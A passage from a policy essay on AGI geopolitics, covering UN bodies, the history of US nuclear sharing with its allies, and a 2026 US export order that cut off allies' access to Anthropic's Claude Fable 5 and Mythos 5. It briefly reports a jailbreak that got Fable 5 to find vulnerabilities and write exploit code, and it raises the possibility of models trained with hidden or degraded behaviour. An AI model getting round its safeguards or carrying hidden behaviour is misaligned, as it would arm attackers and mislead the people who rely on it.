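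The other permanent members would have to agree to such a resolution. China would be very unlikely to vote to forbid itself from building AGI, so the resolution would probably exempt the existing nuclear powers or offer them something in exchange. With an exemption, Brazil or Indonesia could be bound by a rule that didn't apply to the countries most able to misuse AGI. The permanent members might also give way if they believed that the leader could stop other projects without them, as in Voeten's model.

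### An American and a Chinese AGI power compared

Judging by how the United States and China act now, an American AGI power would prefer bodies in which it has a veto, a large share of the votes or a choice of partners. These would include the Security Council, the World Bank, the G7 and its own groups such as Pax Silica, which coordinates technology supply chains. A Chinese AGI power would make more use of WAICO and the General Assembly, where the developing countries that often vote with China are a majority. It might also use the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security group. Leaders of nine of its members, including China and Russia, issued a declaration on AI cooperation, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India, a member since 2017, is not among the nine.

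China might stop supporting UN oversight if it became dominant, since the country in second place has more interest in rules that restrain the first. In 2016, when an international tribunal ruled for the much weaker Philippines over the South China Sea, China declared the ruling void. China may also become less willing to share its technology. Tanner and colleagues report that it has helped other countries more through openly released models than through diplomatic promises, but that commercial pressure is moving its companies towards staged releases.

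American opposition to global AI governance may not be permanent. In 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, its secretary of state chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject, and it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. It was already ahead of China in AI, so its lead alone cannot explain the later change of policy. The change of administration seems a better explanation.

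The United States and China might differ more in how much outsiders could learn. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation at the same meeting where Kratsios, speaking for the US government, rejected global governance. American companies, courts and legislators can release information that a president would prefer to keep secret, at least until the state takes over the leading project. The Chinese Communist Party has more control over what Chinese companies disclose, so a scientific panel would probably find it harder to get information from a Chinese AGI power, even if Beijing praised the panel's work.

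### Whether weak bodies still matter

Defenders of these bodies reply that they shouldn't be judged by whether they have binding power. At an event on the Dialogue covered in a Global Network Initiative report, the moderator said that norms, standards and meetings can provide direction while regulation follows. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, hopes the panel will let all states engage on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity. Without an independent account of what AI can do, a government that lacks its own laboratory may have to rely on the seller's.

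Climate policy is an encouraging precedent up to a point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also only assesses research. Its first report in 1990 helped to bring about the UN climate convention two years later, and governments have argued from its findings ever since. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. An expert panel can show that a problem exists so clearly that governments can't plausibly deny it, but it can't make them act. The IPCC also had an advantage that the AI panel lacks, since no country can keep the temperature of the atmosphere secret.

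A forum also lets smaller states find out that they agree. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Philippine Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the scientific panel, along with Russia and China. The vote did not change American policy, but it showed each government that it would not be alone if it objected.

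Such agreement gives smaller states leverage only if they can act on it together. Suppose the panel found that an AGI power's systems were unsafe. Governments that bought those systems could refuse to renew their contracts, and those that supplied chips or machines could attach conditions to further sales. The AGI power could ignore one refusal much more easily than fifty. The South Centre (2026), a research body of developing countries, asked the Geneva meeting for financing and measurable progress. An AGI power could divide such a coalition by offering both to some of its members.

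## How the United States shared and withheld nuclear weapons among its allies

An American AGI power would probably still want chips, chipmaking machines and bases from its allies, so they could bargain with it better than most countries could. They would also have more to lose, because they rely on the United States for their defence. Allied governments were in a similar position over nuclear weapons. Between 1943 and 1970 the United States agreed to share atomic research with Britain, stopped sharing it, resumed, refused France the same terms, and persuaded West Germany and Japan to do without a bomb.

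### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two fears that allies have: abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when it should, and entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Steps that reduce one fear often increase the other. A government that ties itself closely to its protector is less likely to face an attack alone, but more likely to end up in the protector's wars. The protector faces a related tradeoff, since a firm commitment does more to deter the enemy but a vague one gives the protector more bargaining power over its ally.

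A monopoly on a decisive weapon makes both fears worse. An ally short of tanks can build some or buy them elsewhere, but in 1946 only the United States could supply an ally with atomic bombs. The ally also had no say in when the United States would use its bombs, even though the enemy might retaliate against the ally's cities.

According to Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the physicist Lord Cherwell warned Winston Churchill in 1941, before anyone had a bomb, that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell advised against asking the Americans to do the work because, however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy".

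### Britain cut off and readmitted

Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, and in 1941 its scientists were ahead of the Americans. But Britain showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the Americans had a huge programme, while Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge called British research "a dwindling asset", and the Americans had become reluctant to admit British scientists to their programme.

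Churchill regained British access to the bomb project through the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. A year later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, but Roosevelt never told his government.

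These promises did not hold after the war. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this entitled Britain to American help building its plutonium reactors. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. According to a State Department memorandum, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, American officials also worried about helping to build reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

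In August 1946 Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred sharing information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also restricted data on weapons, and anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. The act made no exception for Britain.

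In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The McMahon Act was only part of the reason. Britain had begun planning to make plutonium in September 1945, and it feared the Soviet Union and wanted to remain a great power. But the act removed the main alternative, sharing in the American programme.

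Britain still had some leverage. It was receiving half the new uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, more than it could use, while the American programme was short of ore. Under the Quebec Agreement, the United States also still needed Britain's consent to use the bomb, a condition the administration had to disclose to an unhappy congressional committee in 1947. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of the ore and its right of consent in exchange for information in nine areas. Arneson concedes that the Americans then shared less than Britain wanted, because an American law, the McMahon Act, restricted cooperation.

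The exposure of Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in 1950 ended the small remaining chance of a joint programme. American bombers had been in Britain since the Berlin airlift, with no explicit agreement on how the Americans would use them. British leaders feared that these bases would attract a Soviet attack, and they did not know the American war plan. Without a bomb of its own, Britain risked being drawn into an American war as well as being abandoned by the United States.

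Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, and in July 1954 Churchill recommended building a hydrogen bomb. Brown writes that building one seemed the only way to restrain one superpower while deterring the other. But Britain's bombs and France's bomb programme did little to help them at Suez in 1956. The United States opposed their attempt to topple Egypt's President Nasser, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hinted at nuclear retaliation.

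Cooperation resumed after the Soviet Union's Sputnik launches in 1957 made Americans feel vulnerable. On 2 July 1958 Congress amended its atomic energy law to allow exchanges of weapons data, but only with allies that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The condition remains in the U.S. Code's *International cooperation* section. Britain was the only ally that met it, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

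The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) let the United States and Britain share information that would improve each other's weapons. The United States agreed to sell Britain a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with enriched uranium for ten years. The agreement barred the transfer of finished weapons, and neither country could pass on what it received without permission. A May 1959 amendment let Britain buy components, according to the UK Parliament's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)*.

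The American refusal to share had not stopped Britain from building a bomb, and by 1958 its main effect was that both countries paid for the same research. Sharing gave the United States a better-armed ally, closer military planning and some influence over what Britain built. It also made Britain dependent on the United States for missiles. Britain cancelled its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to rely on the American Skybolt, but the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962. At Nassau that December, President Kennedy offered Polaris missiles instead, on condition that Britain assign them to NATO. Britain could withdraw them only when its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

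### France and the failed fleet

France tested its first bomb in February 1960. President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would fight a nuclear war for Europe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and in 1961 he asked Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. American strategists had the same worry. According to Ferguson, Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that threats of all-out nuclear war were not credible because the risk of catastrophe was so high.

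France built its own bomb but did not get the treatment Britain had received. The 1958 law also required the president to judge that sharing would not be an unreasonable risk, and American officials distrusted French security and disliked independent arsenals. After Nassau, Kennedy offered France Polaris on terms similar to Britain's, but France did not yet have suitable warheads or submarines. Kustnetsov recounts in *The Multilateral Force debates* that de Gaulle turned him down on 14 January 1963, at the same press conference where he vetoed Britain's entry into the Common Market. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American officials had been secretly helping the French programme since the 1970s. Building a bomb could thus make an ally eligible for help, but Washington still chose when to give it.

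West Germany worried the Americans more. It had promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons on its territory, but it was rich and on the front line, and it might still decide to build them, perhaps with French help. The United States therefore promoted the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships with Polaris missiles and crews from several NATO countries. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose of the force was to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own weapons. The History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes* reports that he also threatened to consider "hauling out" American forces from Western Europe if West Germany broke its promise.

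The fleet never sailed. France refused to join, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to German sailors anywhere near the missiles. The plan also left de Gaulle's question unresolved, because an ally that feared American hesitation would have helped pay for missiles that it could not fire without American consent. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964.

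### Guarantees in place of possession

Two less ambitious arrangements lasted. Under nuclear sharing, the United States kept its own warheads in Europe, where American troops guarded them, and trained European crews to deliver them in wartime. Electronic locks, which the United States began fitting in the 1960s, prevented anyone from arming the weapons without a code. In the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO established in December 1966, allied defence ministers regularly discussed when and how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The warheads in Europe eased allies' fears that the United States would abandon them, while the planning meetings eased their fears of being drawn into a war they did not want. West Germans especially feared such a war, since many of the shorter-range weapons would have exploded on German soil.

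The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, formalised the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in international law. Countries that had tested a device before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised not to transfer them. All other members gave up the right to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised a right to civilian nuclear energy and committed all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. American officials argued that nuclear sharing complied with the treaty because the United States kept control of the warheads until war broke out, when the treaty would no longer apply.

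West Germany feared that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would make it a second-class power. It signed in 1969 on condition that American protection continued, according to Rühle's *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). In 1965, soon after China's first nuclear test, President Johnson had assured Japan's prime minister that the United States would defend Japan. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

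Such a promise to defend an ally, backed by the protector's own most powerful weapons, is called extended deterrence. More than thirty countries now rely on the United States for it. The United States promises only that it will not rule out a nuclear response. Rühle, who spent over thirty years on NATO's international staff, points out that it has never promised to sacrifice New York for an ally's capital.

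Such an uncertain promise could be enough to keep an ally from building its own bomb. Let *p* be the chance that the ally is attacked and its protector fails to help, L the loss it would suffer in that case, and C the loss from building a bomb, including the expense and the protector's anger. If a bomb would remove the danger, the ally should build one when *p*L > C. Suppose L is 1,000 and C is 60. If *p* is 10%, the expected loss from an attack is 100, so the ally builds a bomb. If American troops and shared weapons reduce *p* to 5%, the expected loss falls to 50, so the ally doesn't build one. The protector can also raise C, as Kennedy did by threatening to withdraw American troops.

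The condition leaves out prestige, which mattered in London and Paris, and the chance that a bomb programme might provoke an attack. But it does explain why the United States had to work so hard to reassure its allies. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took a 95% chance to reassure the Europeans.

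Rühle gives American protection nearly all the credit for keeping rich allies non-nuclear. This may overstate its role, since Sweden and Switzerland also considered building bombs and decided against it without any formal American guarantee. Japan had a guarantee, but it also built a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium, which would let it make weapons fairly quickly. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) treat this latent capability as a model for European AI. If they are right, Japan accepted the American guarantee partly because it could build its own weapons if the guarantee failed.

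### What an AI guarantee would promise

An AGI power could promise to use its best AI systems to respond to an AI-assisted attack on an ally, for example by repairing hacked power grids or disabling the attacker's networks. If the attacker had no nuclear weapons, keeping this promise would be far less dangerous for the protector than keeping a nuclear one, so allies would have less reason to doubt it than de Gaulle had to doubt the American nuclear guarantee.

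But a protector with no comparable rival would have less reason to make or keep such a promise. Snyder observes that the United States needed Western Europe mainly to contain Soviet power. An AGI power's allies would know that it did not need them to contain a rival.

A defence promise would also not cover most uses of AI. West Germany and Japan could become rich without nuclear weapons, which were no use for making cars or steel, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left them free to build reactors. Civilian and military AI would be much harder to separate, because the same model might design a factory and search for weaknesses in an enemy's software. An ally that agreed not to build AGI would therefore need a promise of access to the technology as well as protection.

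That promise would have to specify which model it covers. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, suggests that America may keep the best models for itself and let allies have the next best, as it kept the F-22 fighter and sold them the F-35. In cyber conflict, the article argues, a defender using version 4 of a model could lose to an attacker whose version 5 finds just one more weakness. An ally might accept an older model for its tax office but not for its air defences.

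Dependence on a protector's AI would also change the risk of entrapment. Data centres on an ally's territory that ran the protector's military systems could become targets, like the American bomber bases in Britain. The protector could also stop an ally from acting alone. In 1956 the United States used financial pressure to end the Suez operation. If British forces had planned their air strikes with American AI, Washington might have been able to stop the strikes by switching it off.

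### Whether an ally could check

No one can test a nuclear guarantee without a war, so allies look for indirect evidence, such as American troops who would die in the first attack. A promise of access to AI is easier to check in one respect. Allies would use the models every day, so they would notice at once if the models stopped working.

Allies might not notice subtler changes. A provider could reduce the computing power behind an ally's version, or train it to give poor advice on a few sensitive subjects. Regular tests would probably catch a general decline, but they could easily miss behaviour that appeared only in a crisis. An ally's tests also could not show how much better the protector's unreleased models were.

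An ally would be safer with a copy of the weights in its own data centres, where the United States could not alter or withdraw them. But the copy would become outdated, and each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights. American officials who remember Fuchs would have good reason to refuse. They might prefer to store encrypted weights abroad, with keys that only the United States could supply, much as electronic locks let American warheads stay in Europe. This would make theft harder, but the United States could still cut the ally off.

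A treaty could at least require warning before a country stops sharing. Under the 1958 agreement, neither Britain nor the United States could end the exchange of information on its own for the first ten years. After that, either could do so at five-year intervals, with a year's notice. Each government could still withhold a particular item it judged too risky to share, but British scientists would keep the knowledge they had already gained. Foreign users of the two American models in June 2026 had no notice period and could not keep using the models once their access ended.

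Britain got its terms after building a bomb without American help. An ally with no advanced AI of its own would be negotiating from a position closer to that of West Germany, which got a security guarantee and a seat at the planning meetings.

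## Allies that depend on access to American AI models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, every American ally lost access to two American AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. No allied government had a say in it. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations look for weaknesses in important software before attackers find them. Foreign customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September.

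### The directive and the dispute over it

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He made no exception for allies. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

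American citizens were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept working.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's explanation that a trusted partner, which turned out to be Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave the model the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that the model had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

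Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but denied that it was dangerous. When its staff gave other models the same problems, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested could write the same exploit code. If those tests were fair, other models, including a Chinese one, already gave allies any dangerous capability that the order withheld. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

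Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government has said much less about how it reached its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's case, but officials may reasonably have worried on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, since only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities.

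### A new use of export law

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get the item.

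Both powers existed before June, but Lutnick used them in new ways. Export controls usually apply when someone sends goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A person in Tokyo who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the model stays on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese.

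An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. If courts agreed, a president might have to persuade Congress before repeating the cut-off. If not, any American company that sells AI over the internet could receive a similar letter.

Kessler told the House committee that this kind of letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. So Lutnick could issue the order without the State Department's formal approval, even though the department would have to explain it to allied governments.

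### How the controls came off

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a French engineer at one of these organisations could use the model even though the French government could not.

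The rest of the controls ended on 30 June, when Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on security for future models, and report malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before.

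In the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power for government research. Foreign governments got no comparable promise, not even of a warning before the next cut-off. Kessler later said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the officially voluntary review process that President Trump had ordered in June.

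OpenAI accepted limits without receiving such a letter. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said this should not become the long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that by September, American companies were keen to join the list of trusted partners but did not understand how it worked. A foreign ministry would have had an even harder time planning around it.

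### Allies ask to be let in

The cut-off came just before leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France, where they discussed access for "trusted partners". The European Commission had already warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". The same governments faced the issue again at the NATO summit in Ankara in early July. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decided which members could use the models best suited to cyber operations, and expected the argument to be confined to informal talks.

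The Commission tried to reduce its vulnerability while it kept negotiating with Anthropic for access to its models. On 7 July it presented a cybersecurity plan for AI, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) linked to Europe's reliance on American models. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

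BDM reports five months of negotiations, so they began around April, when Anthropic released the first Mythos model, and well before Lutnick's letter. Some of the delay must therefore have come from Anthropic's own caution about who should have a powerful hacking tool. But after June the company could not decide alone, and an ally that wanted the model had to satisfy Washington too. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to the remaining American and international members of Glasswing.

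Fable 5, the public model, was available again in less than three weeks. Mythos 5 mattered most for national defence because it was better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but it did not reach the EU's agency until about three months after its release.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain has a closer relationship with the American labs than the EU does. Its AI Security Institute routinely tests new models before release and helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This did not protect British users in June, and in September the institute's own access came into question.

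Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. An American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had not lost all access, since it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the effect. The news came the same week Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York proposing that the institute play a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

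The White House reversed its decision within about two weeks of those reports. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan credited a summit with King Charles that had brought together ministers and technology executives. He was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

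In two pilot projects, the British government had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. Without the best models, it would be slower to find new ones, and attackers with better tools might find them first. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, an American restriction could keep a model from Britain while a hostile state used a stolen copy.

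Some American politicians want allies to have more secure access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued in November that Washington should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* also reports that she wants a unified "Western stack" of software. Her party had just won a majority in Congress, so she may be able to write such access into law. Until such a law passes, allies' access depends on decisions that an administration can reverse in a fortnight, as happened with Britain, without the notice periods in the 1958 nuclear agreement.

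### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is the closest thing the United States and its partners have to a treaty on the AI supply chain. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. On 15 November 2026, those six countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, is not one of the ten signatories.

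The declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and computer networks. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promise to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They also call for coordinated action against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions, and non-market policies and practices". Anews adds that the members will diversify their suppliers and set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

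American officials present this as mutual dependence. "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone," the State Department said, using the administration's new abbreviation for AI. In December the department had said that Pax Silica would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure customers. It denied that the aim was to isolate any country, but China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

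Allies have a different reason for doubt. Since June, their reliance on American models has also fitted the description of a coercive dependency. Neither VOA nor Anews reports any American promise to keep those models available or to give notice before withdrawing them. Members do promise to help stop theft and smuggling, which protects American technology in particular. The bargain would be more equal if a member could invoke the language on economic coercion against an American licence requirement as well as a Chinese one.

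Still, the United States needs its partners. It buys memory chips from South Korea and chipmaking materials from Japan, and if the Netherlands signs, the group will include the home of ASML, whose machines have no substitute. But a manufacturer with stockpiled materials can continue production for a while after deliveries stop, while a user of a remote AI model loses it as soon as access is cut off. The two sides can therefore depend on each other over a year even if only the allies are vulnerable over a few days, and in a crisis those few days may matter more.

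### Four ways to have access

A customer using an AI model remotely sends each request with a key that identifies the account. The provider checks the key, runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer. The provider can end access just by refusing the key, without inspections or stopping shipments, and the customer has no copy of the model to fall back on.

Buying the service through another company does not protect an ally's access if that company depends on the same provider. Fable 5 also disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds until Anthropic restored it after the controls ended. A provider could also easily give an ally a weaker model without saying so, since Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but a provider under secret orders might not.

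Hosting an American model on allied soil makes the ally's access only slightly more secure if an American company holds the encryption keys or runs the data centre remotely. Anthropic is considering several countries, including Australia, for a second site to train its models. Such a site would give Australia jobs and some legal authority over the building, but the company would still have to obey American law. If an ally's own staff held unencrypted weights and could run them, Washington could ban further use and punish the ally for ignoring the ban, but it could not shut the model down.

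Ending chip sales to an ally hurts it more slowly than cutting off its access to a model, because chips already installed keep working unless someone has built in a way to disable them remotely. The ally falls behind as its chips wear out and others buy more. Suppose Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing power and the world's total doubles every year. If Europe could buy no more chips, its share would fall to 2.5% after one year and 1.25% after two, even if none of its chips failed. That would be serious, but it would leave time to negotiate or find another supplier. An ally with plenty of chips but no model weights would still depend on whoever supplies the model.

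Access is hardest to revoke when a government has downloaded a model's open weights, because the developer can then withhold only later versions. However, open models lag some months behind the best closed ones. Their developers are also mostly Chinese, and a government may worry that these developers have trained hidden behaviour into the models, though it can at least test a fixed copy for as long as it likes.

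| Form of access | What the supplier can do | How soon the ally loses capability | What the ally keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | Refuse requests | Minutes to hours | Earlier answers |
| Model on allied soil, supplier holds the keys | Withhold keys or shut it down | Hours to days | The building, perhaps the chips |
| Model on allied soil, ally holds readable weights | Withhold updates and apply pressure | Months, as the model ages | A working model |
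| Imported chips | Stop sales, repairs and software support | Months to years | Chips already installed |
| Downloaded open weights | Withhold the next version | Months, as the model ages | A working model |

The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the remote service, for which there was a real case in June. They suggest that allies must usually choose between the best model and the most secure access to one. Anthropic still sells its newest public model as a remote service, either directly or through the same three American clouds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An ally could protect itself by using such a model for most work while keeping an open-weight one ready for services that must not stop. The open-weight model would be worse, but it could keep a hospital's systems running if the remote one were switched off.

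### Leverage or lost credibility

The episode can be read as proof of American leverage. A single cabinet secretary withdrew a leading technology from every foreign country in one evening, without new legislation or a formal review by other departments. The EU and Britain then spent weeks or months asking for access. Future cutoffs may also do less harm to Americans. The June withdrawal hurt American customers as much as foreign ones because Anthropic could not tell them apart. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. If companies adopt such controls, a future president could cut off one country without affecting users elsewhere.

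The United States wanted safer models and more cooperation from Anthropic, and it got both. It did not use the cut-off to demand anything from its allies. The episode therefore shows that Washington can deny allies a model, but not that it can make them change a policy. For that, it would have to tell an ally what to change and convince it that access would return if it complied. An ally that expected another cut-off anyway would have little reason to comply.

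The other reading is that Washington damaged its credibility and pushed its allies to look for other suppliers. By a version of the earlier condition for when an ally should build its own bomb, an ally should pay for an alternative supplier when *qaD* > *K*, where *q* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *D* is the damage a cut-off would do, *a* is the share of that damage the alternative would prevent, and *K* is the alternative's yearly cost. Suppose *D* is 1,000, *K* is 40 and the alternative would prevent all the damage. If an ally puts the chance of a cut-off at 2%, the expected saving is 20 a year, so it doesn't pay for the alternative. If an event like the June order raises its estimate to 5%, the expected saving rises to 50, so it does.

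So far there is more evidence that allies are worried about depending on American AI than that they are moving away from it. The Commission drew up its plan and Narayan spoke frankly about dependence, but Brussels and London both worked hard to get more American AI. Britain and India signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after the cut-off. This is hedging, which means cooperating with a stronger state while keeping alternatives in case it turns unreliable. Allies would also act this way if their alternatives were not yet good enough. But new data centres and models take years to build, so the decisions allies made in the summer of 2026 might not have visible results until 2028 or later.

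The same condition suggests that AGI could make an unreliable supplier harder to leave. If the leader's systems were so much better that an ally's own model could prevent only half the damage, *a* would fall to 0.5. At a 5% chance of a cut-off, the saving would then be 25, less than the cost of 40, and the ally would stay with a supplier it didn't trust. But D would also grow as AGI spread through the ally's economy and armed forces. If D doubled to 2,000, the saving would return to 50 and it would again be worth building the alternative. Whether an AGI power's allies would put up with cut-offs or prepare for them depends on whether *a* falls faster than D grows, and the June episode doesn't show which would happen.

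It was a very mild test, because the models had been available for only three days. Few foreign users could have built anything important on them, and they could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models. Losing a system that had run an ally's power grid and air defences for five years would do far more harm, and the ally might accept terms that no one would have considered in June. It might also retaliate more forcefully, for example by withholding supplies the leader needed.

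In June, allies also had help from Anthropic, whose interests partly matched theirs. The company announced the order the day it arrived, publicly disputed the reason for it, and worked to get its foreign customers back. If a single AGI power ran its leading project as a state secret, an ally might learn of a cut-off only when its systems stopped, and no one inside the project would be free to argue the ally's case.

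## What states without frontier AI can do

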